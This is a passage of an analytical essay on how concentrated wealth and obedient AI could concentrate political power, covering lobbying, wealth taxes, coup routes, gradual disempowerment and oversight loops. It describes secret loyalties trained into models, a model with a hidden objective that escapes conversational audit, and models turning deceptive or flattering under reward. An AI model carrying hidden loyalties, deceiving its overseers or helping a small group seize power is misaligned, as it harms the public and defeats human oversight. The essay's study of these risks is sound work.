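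Money works better for blocking a law than for passing one. A federal bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so an opponent can stop it by winning any one of the three. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, including 67 senators, and the Democrats will have 56. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that no AI rules could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Four-fifths of the public can therefore want a law for years without getting it, even if the industry's candidates lose.

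Many of these barriers are much older than AI companies, and they also stopped the industry from getting its block on state laws passed. Concentrated wealth seems to have weakened some rules and delayed others, but it has not defeated a determined majority in a state. Even a short delay matters for AI, because a law that arrives two years late may miss the most dangerous models it was written for. Pressure can also work without money. For example, the White House urged the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia to drop his AI transparency bill, and he withdrew it. He has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill.

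### Rules that shut out rivals

Opponents of AI regulation often accuse its supporters of the kind of regulatory capture Stigler described. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would suit it. Anthropic does lobby for rules while selling AI, so it is reasonable to ask who would find those rules hardest to follow.

The rules it has supported so far would do little to keep newcomers out. California's SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties only on large developers. Even if the law covered everyone, a $5 million audit would hardly deter a newcomer that could afford a $1 billion training run, because it would add only 0.5% to the cost. One of Wei and colleagues' experts dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers for the same reason.

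Export controls are a more plausible example. Anthropic has long called for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, and such limits would hold back Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose cheap open-weight models compete with its own. But there is also a serious security argument for the limits, so a company's gain from a rule doesn't prove capture. The antitrust protections that OpenAI has discussed with officials are similarly ambiguous. They would let competitors exchange information, which could help them slow down together or collude.

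A post called *reverse regulatory capture* describes how industry interests raise the alarm about regulatory capture to stop regulation, which works best on people who already distrust big business. Wei and colleagues likewise doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture. One way to test such an accusation is to ask the accuser for a version of the rule that spares small companies. If the accuser opposes that version too, it probably wasn't worried about newcomers.

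Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI agency would also attract lawyers, teachers, doctors and other professionals whose income AI threatens. They could push it to ban useful services in the name of safety. These groups are large and fairly well off rather than extremely rich, so spreading wealth more evenly wouldn't remove the danger.

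### Taxing great fortunes

In a September 2026 essay in Mint, Kaushik Basu proposed a tax on the super-rich, which would address concentrated wealth directly. He argues that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by going fast whatever the others do, but all end up worse off. He accepts that they need to coordinate, but doubts that this would be enough, because China could surge ahead. He wants the tax to keep a few very rich people from using AI to seize power, and would give the proceeds to people below a certain income.

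Basu argues that a monopoly on AI would be dangerous, pointing out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when nobody else had them. Restraint came after other countries built their own. This is a single case from the last weeks of a world war. Deterrence also works only against someone who decides to attack, so it wouldn't prevent an accident with a badly trained AI system, and such an accident becomes more likely if more developers race.

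In practice, the tax would also take money from founders without taking away much of their control. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, according to Fortune. At Anthropic, the founders' majority comes from one special share, so they could sell ordinary stock to pay the tax and still outvote everyone else. Limits on special voting shares would do more to reduce founders' power over AI systems.

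A moderate tax wouldn't reduce political spending much either. Even if a tax took half of a $500 billion fortune, the $445 million that Musk spent on the midterms would be less than 0.2% of what was left. Meta's committees and Anthropic's gifts drew on company money, which a tax on personal wealth wouldn't apply to. A direct limit on campaign spending would be more effective, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the US Constitution protects independent spending of this kind.

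The tax would also fall on people who pay for alignment research, since so much of that money has come from a few fortunes. The government could make up for this by spending some of the revenue on the same work, though Basu's plan sends the money to poorer households. In the tax's favour, it would make winning the race slightly less attractive. A yearly rate of 2% would take about a third of a fortune over 20 years if the fortune didn't grow. That might make an investor less eager to race, but probably not a founder who is driven by fame or distrust of a rival.

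A cheaper measure would be to hire more engineers at regulators, which would address the shortage of expertise that Wei and colleagues' experts described. A hundred engineers at $500,000 a year would cost a regulator $50 million a year, less than half of what the two AI networks spent on the midterms. Wiblin wants Congress to fund CAISI, the federal body most likely to regulate AI, through a bill that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence budget.

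## If AI obeys only a few people, has alignment succeeded?

Aligning a superintelligent system with even one person is very hard, but suppose engineers manage it and every AI system does what its owner wants. Direct alignment is then complete, though social alignment may still fail because an owner can want things that harm everyone else.

People usually rely on elections, courts and regulators to restrain the powerful. These all depend on the fact that a ruler needs many people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Obedient AI could do the work instead.

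### Rulers who need nobody

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them held back from using force, and within hours enough legislators had entered the building to vote 190 to 0 against martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the vote partly to the soldiers' passive conduct. Armed robots that obeyed the president would presumably have kept the legislators out.

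Dean Ball made the general argument in September 2026, in the essay that launched *AI Futures*, the blog of a research team at OpenAI, though he was giving his own views rather than the company's. Political power, he wrote, has always rested on the labour of soldiers and police who enforce a government's orders, officials who administer them, and taxpayers who cover the cost. If autonomous weapons replace the soldiers, software replaces the officials and the output of data centres funds the state, rulers no longer have to bargain with the public. Elections could continue but mean very little. Ball borrowed a phrase from James Madison, who doubted in the 1780s that "parchment barriers", or written limits on power, could restrain people determined to exceed them.

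Oil states offer a partial test, since a government funded by oil depends less on its taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that oil had not made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence is mixed, and it covers only part of the argument, because even the richest oil monarchs have needed soldiers.

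A ruler with a robot army would still depend on people who make chips, run power stations and repair robots, many of them in other countries. AI would have to take over most of that work before the ruler could ignore everyone else.

Ball wants several centres of power strong enough to check one another, as the American founders did. He doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which any individual can easily kill thousands of people is dangerous too. He also wants high-stakes actions by AI systems to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. Tracing would help a court find out who ordered a crime, but would do little against a president whom no court could remove. Ball presents these ideas as starting points for research. He works for one of the companies whose power would need checking, though he wrote that no company or oligopoly should control the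 economy.

### How likely is rule by a few?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Forethought carried the estimate in its newsletter in November. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both would therefore put the overall risk from this source at about 11 or 12%.

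Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%. These are less likely, according to nonplus, mainly because the company's own government would notice the threat and could intervene.

These figures have wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and no past event is similar enough to check them against. The estimates also depend on how small the group must be. An oligarchy of 100 families would not count, although it might treat everyone else just as badly. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines the problem by whether a small group can "severely disempower a majority of people" in a way that becomes entrenched,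 rather than by a headcount.

The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total. If the ranking is roughly right, a tax on great fortunes would leave most of the danger in place, because a head of government doesn't need a fortune. Private concentration still matters for the route in which a president allies with an AI company. A president who needed help from 50 companies would have to persuade 50 boards, and some would probably refuse or tell a newspaper, but with five leading laboratories, one willing founder might be enough.

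Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is less confident that governments could contain a company. She expects countries to depend on AI for protection from other people's AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. The leading developers are now within a few months of one another, which limits what any of them could do alone. But if AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of research at the old pace. The leading company's government might not notice in time, particularly if the company kept its best models to itself.

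*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them personally, so that a general, for example, would no longer need his colonels' support. A few people could keep sole access to AI abilities useful for a coup, such as planning and hacking. Or someone could train a secret loyalty into a model before a government bought it. That model would be a success for direct alignment from the perspective of the person who planted the loyalty.

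However, a few people could gain control of AI without plotting to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the first project to build AGI has to decide what constitution, or set of governing rules, its systems will follow. The obvious default is to let the project's board settle unclear cases and make any changes. The board would then control those systems and the ones they went on to build. If the systems quickly became superintelligent, a board set up to run a research project could end up governing a large part of the world.

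### Losing control while every system obeys

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without a coup, a rebellion by machines or even a sudden jump in what AI can do. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people a good deal of what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
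3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to influence the laws on replacing workers.
6. If all these systems drift together, people may lose the power to command resources or affect decisions, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

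The economy is the most developed example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and people can spend mainly because they earn wages. Companies that replace staff with AI would cut costs, and competitors would have to do the same. People would then have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

This could happen while everyone grew richer. Households might live comfortably on dividends or government payments as their share of economic decisions fell towards zero. In a harsher version, households could not afford necessities. If a data centre could profitably pay a dollar for a unit of electricity and a family could afford only 20 cents, the power company would sell to the data centre.

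Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, which suggests that earlier machines didn't start this process. The narrower measure of pay and benefits has fallen since about 1970, but neither measure shows what would happen if machines could do nearly every job.

The fourth step has some support from experiments. Models that El and Zou trained to win sales and votes became more deceptive, although not in every case. The fifth step also has support, since AI companies spend their profits on lobbying and elections, with mixed results.

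The third step is the weakest. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote and because their children expect to grow old. So people can keep their influence long after the economy stops needing their labour. But pensioners share their interests with tens of millions of workers whom governments do need, and no democracy has had to look after a population in which almost nobody was useful to the state.

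The best-known reply is that people who own obedient AI would still be in charge. For example, an investor with an obedient and very capable AI adviser could ask whether she was losing control of her company, and the adviser would tell her and suggest what to do. When the paper came out, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote on LessWrong that he doubted such a loss of control was plausible if developers could align individual systems with their designers' intentions at little extra cost. He was more worried about a few people using AI to grab power.

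That is a strong reply for the investor. It may still fail if the remedy costs money and her competitors don't adopt it, since a company that insists on human review could lose business to one that doesn't. Obedient AI could help here too, by negotiating agreements among the owners and checking that everyone kept them. No one knows whether it would do so quickly enough.

People who own very little get no comfort from the reply. The richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of household-owned stock. If Greenblatt is right, the humans who stay in control will not include most people.

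### Aligned parts, misaligned whole

Even the owners could suffer from AI systems that obey them perfectly. For example, 100,000 customers of a bank might each tell an AI agent to protect their savings. A rumour then spreads that the bank is in trouble. The last customers to withdraw may get nothing, so every agent moves its owner's money within seconds. Although each agent does what its owner wanted, together they cause the failure of a bank that was sound that morning, which none of the owners wanted.

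Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment doesn't normally "compose", so joining aligned systems together need not produce an aligned group. Even an aligned group can do harm once it meets competitors, institutions and changing incentives. Großmann cites recent work in which organisations of several AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

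The paper's other two claims are more ambitious. The first is that "human values" do not give AI a fixed target, because people disagree and change their minds, and the AI itself may influence those changes. The second is that nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet even a clear target in every situation. This claim draws on mathematical results showing that some safety properties are impossible, or hopelessly slow, to check in general. Those results describe the worst case, so engineers can still check a particular program, such as an autopilot, quite thoroughly. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions.

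The problem of composition gives only limited support to critics of concentrated wealth. Bank runs happened long before AI and would happen even in a country where everyone had equal savings. More owners also means more separately aligned systems that can interfere with one another. If one person owned all the deposits, her agent would have no reason to rush to withdraw them before others did. The argument does show that giving everyone a loyal AI is not enough to achieve social alignment.

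### Would the winners share?

Optimists about rule by a few argue that generosity would cost the rulers almost nothing, because they would have more money than they could ever spend. World output is about $14,000 per person a year. If superintelligent AI made the economy 1,000 times larger and its owners gave away just 1%, everyone else would get about $140,000 a year each.

They also argue that rulers in such a position would be better than history suggests. Tyrants have often been cruel because they feared being overthrown and killed, or because they wanted land, rubber or labour that belonged to other people. A ruler protected and supplied by superintelligent AI would have neither motive. Such a ruler might also avoid honest blunders. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries in a year, and met the target partly by slaughtering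 dairy cows and breeding stock. The herds collapsed, and he killed himself in 1960. An honest AI adviser could have warned Soviet leaders that the promise was absurd.

The pessimists first point to how much the very rich give now. The very rich already have more than they can spend, and few of them are afraid of being overthrown. Yet *Forbes*, which scores the 400 richest Americans on their giving, has found for years that most of those it can score have given away less than 5% of their wealth. That figure is a little unfair to them, because *Forbes* counts money only when it reaches a working charity. This excludes sums waiting in a donor's own foundation and promises, such as the one by Anthropic's founders to give away 80%.

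The figure is consistent with the optimists' arithmetic, since in their example a donor who gave only 1% would still make everyone rich. But it weakens the claim that security and abundance make people generous, because giving hasn't kept pace with the largest fortunes. Gifts also depend on what the giver cares about. A ruler might spend the surplus on monuments, on colonising other planets, or on a religion that the recipients have to join.

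An honest AI adviser won't help a ruler who doesn't want to hear the truth. OpenAI's experience shows that rewarding a model for pleasing people can make it flatter them, and a ruler who shouted at unwelcome answers would be giving the same kind of feedback. Großmann's warning that AI can change the values it is judged by also applies here. After ten years of conversation with an AI that was very good at pleasing him, a ruler might sincerely want things that would have appalled him at the start.

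People can also get rich without having a say in what happens. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which voters elect whoever offers the best material rewards and are happy because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what the country invests in and shape what people believe. Many people might accept that bargain, but their income would depend on the oligarchs' goodwill, and they would have no leverage if the oligarchs changed their minds.

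Dictatorships have often softened or ended when the dictator died. Spain, for example, became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death in 1975. AI might remove this last check by keeping a ruler alive much longer, or by carrying out a dead ruler's instructions indefinitely. 80,000 Hours expects this kind of concentrated power to reinforce itself, because the people who hold it can use their AI to keep it. The optimists may well be right about the average ruler, but if the world has only one ruler, that ruler could be worse than average.

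### When better alignment makes misuse worse

An AI system that ignores its owner is a poor tool for a tyrant, so progress in alignment also makes AI more useful to bad people. Let a be the chance that a powerful system obeys its owner, x the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, and m the chance that the owner uses an obedient system to cause one. The total risk is

(1 − a) × x + a × m

Suppose the risk of disaster is 50% from an AI that nobody controls and 10% from one that obeys its owner. If better alignment raises the chance that the AI obeys from 50% to 90%, the risk from misuse grows from 5% to 9%, but the total risk falls from 30% to 14%. If the risk from an obedient AI is 60% instead, the total rises from 55% to 59%. Alignment research therefore does more harm than good only when the owner is more dangerous than an AI that nobody controls. That could be true of a few people, but it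 is hard to believe of most of those likely to own such a system.

The formula leaves out the owner's decision whether to use the system. A dictator would hesitate to give machines control of his army if they might turn on him. Once he trusted them, he would use them, so the danger from misuse could grow faster than the formula implies. For the same reason, a developer might release a system that had become safe enough for the developer's purposes but not for the public.

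Some misuse is already possible with existing alignment methods. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that methods for preventing harmful answers also work for censorship and manipulation. The developer decides which answers count as bad, so the same kind of training can make a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb or refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China's DeepSeek has released models that do the latter.

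Changing whom the AI obeys is a more sensible response than stopping work on alignment, because stopping would leave everyone with AI that nobody controls. Davidson and colleagues propose setting rules for the legitimate use of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several institutions a share of the most powerful AI. For example, a military system could refuse to act inside its own country unless the president, the legislature and a court had all approved. This requirement goes further than the law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues want, because it would not depend on one official's reading of the law.

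Dario Amodei has suggested something similar for whole companies. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a CBS interview from September 2026 in which he worried that "one single government could abuse this technology" as easily as a company could. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, though he thought this would take years to arrange.

The difficulty is that somebody has to write the rules and be able to change them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out how Claude should behave. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that companies remain free to ignore such advice, and that nobody has asked the public whether to build the technology at all. Making the advice binding would answer the first objection. The second is harder to answer,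 because a vote in one country wouldn't stop developers in another.

The extreme case is an AI that answers to no particular person and makes the important decisions itself. Researchers and executives were arguing about such a "handover" in late 2026. Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic favoured surrendering some decisions to superintelligent AI, and Amodei indignantly denied holding it. In *AI #197*, thezvi opposes a handover but warns that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse in some way. An AI that takes no orders can't serve a tyrant, but its designers also can't correct it if they gave it the wrong values. A handover is therefore safe only if they got those values right the first time.

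### Is it better to have rulers who disagree?

If a small group ends up with power over AI, its members could share one moral outlook or hold several. The case for variety is that nobody knows which moral views are right, and most people in the past approved of things that now seem monstrous. Ten rulers with different views are more likely than one to include somebody who notices a terrible mistake.

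Ten people who share power can also trade. If one of them cares intensely about ending factory farming and the other nine hardly mind either way, she can give up her claim on a distant planet in exchange for their agreement to end it, and all ten are satisfied. A single ruler who did not care about animals would have no reason to help them.

The case against variety among rulers is that one vicious ruler might ruin everything. If each ruler independently has a 5% chance of being vicious, the chance that at least one of ten is vicious is 40%, while the chance that a majority of six or more are vicious is about three in a million. So ten rulers are far safer than one if they have to decide by majority, but far more dangerous if each has a weapon that could destroy the rest. Which case applies depends on whether AI makes attack easier than defence, and on whether the rulers control one system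 together or ten separately.

Rivals with separate AI systems may race, make threats or strike first out of fear, and a ruler who would otherwise be kind may not be when threatened. This is the best argument for a single ruler, and models of AI races support having fewer developers for the same reason.

The 5% chances would not really be independent either, because the same contest would have selected all ten people, and it might favour ruthless ones. Five founders of AI companies can disagree about taxes and religion and still agree that the technology should arrive quickly and that they are the right people to build it. A group like that provides much less protection than five people with independent views would. Requiring agreement from a legislature, a court and a foreign government would add more variety than adding five more founders.

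### The way back to technical alignment

Using obedient AI to concentrate power could eventually undo the technical success of making AI obedient. Developers have to test every new generation of AI, and people who can object help them find faults. If AI replaces those people, or if they become afraid to speak up, developers will find fewer faults.

Suppose a serious fault is so subtle that each independent person has only a 2% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 98% with 200 such people, but 33% with 20. If each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of carrying an unnoticed fault that leads to loss of control, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 generations is 18%. If the chance per generation is 3%, the total rises to 46%.

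AI reviewers could replace the missing people and might be much better at the job. Some models do object, and in Vaid's experiment Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. But 200 copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, so together they may catch little more than one would. And if a company trained its AI reviewers to please its managers, they would be no more independent than the Gujarat auditors.

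In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. If the model's owner had allowed only one team to examine it, and only by talking to it, the objective would probably have stayed hidden.

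The table shows how well the evidence supports each step of the loop.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI replaces people who could refuse orders | Conjecture for armies and governments, though AI already does a good deal of AI research |
| People whose work nobody needs lose political influence | Mixed: studies of oil states disagree, and pensioners have kept theirs |
| With fewer independent people, fewer faults come to light | Some: employees exposed 17% of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, and access decided the result of Anthropic's experiment |
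| Unnoticed faults last into later systems | Some: Anthropic missed a gap in its safety filters for eleven months |
| The faults lead to loss of control, even for the owner | Conjecture |

AI could also help counter the concentration of power. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, work that now takes time and expertise. The same tools could let a small charity examine a developer's safety report in an afternoon, provided that the charity's AI doesn't secretly favour the developer and the developer publishes a report worth examining.

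The loop also depends on developers having to align AI repeatedly. Großmann thinks they will, because new systems and circumstances keep creating new ways to fail. If the first obedient superintelligence could reliably align all its successors, faults would stop accumulating, and the owner could silence every critic without losing control of the machines. That would be worse for everyone else, because the owner would no longer need to listen to anybody to keep AI under control.
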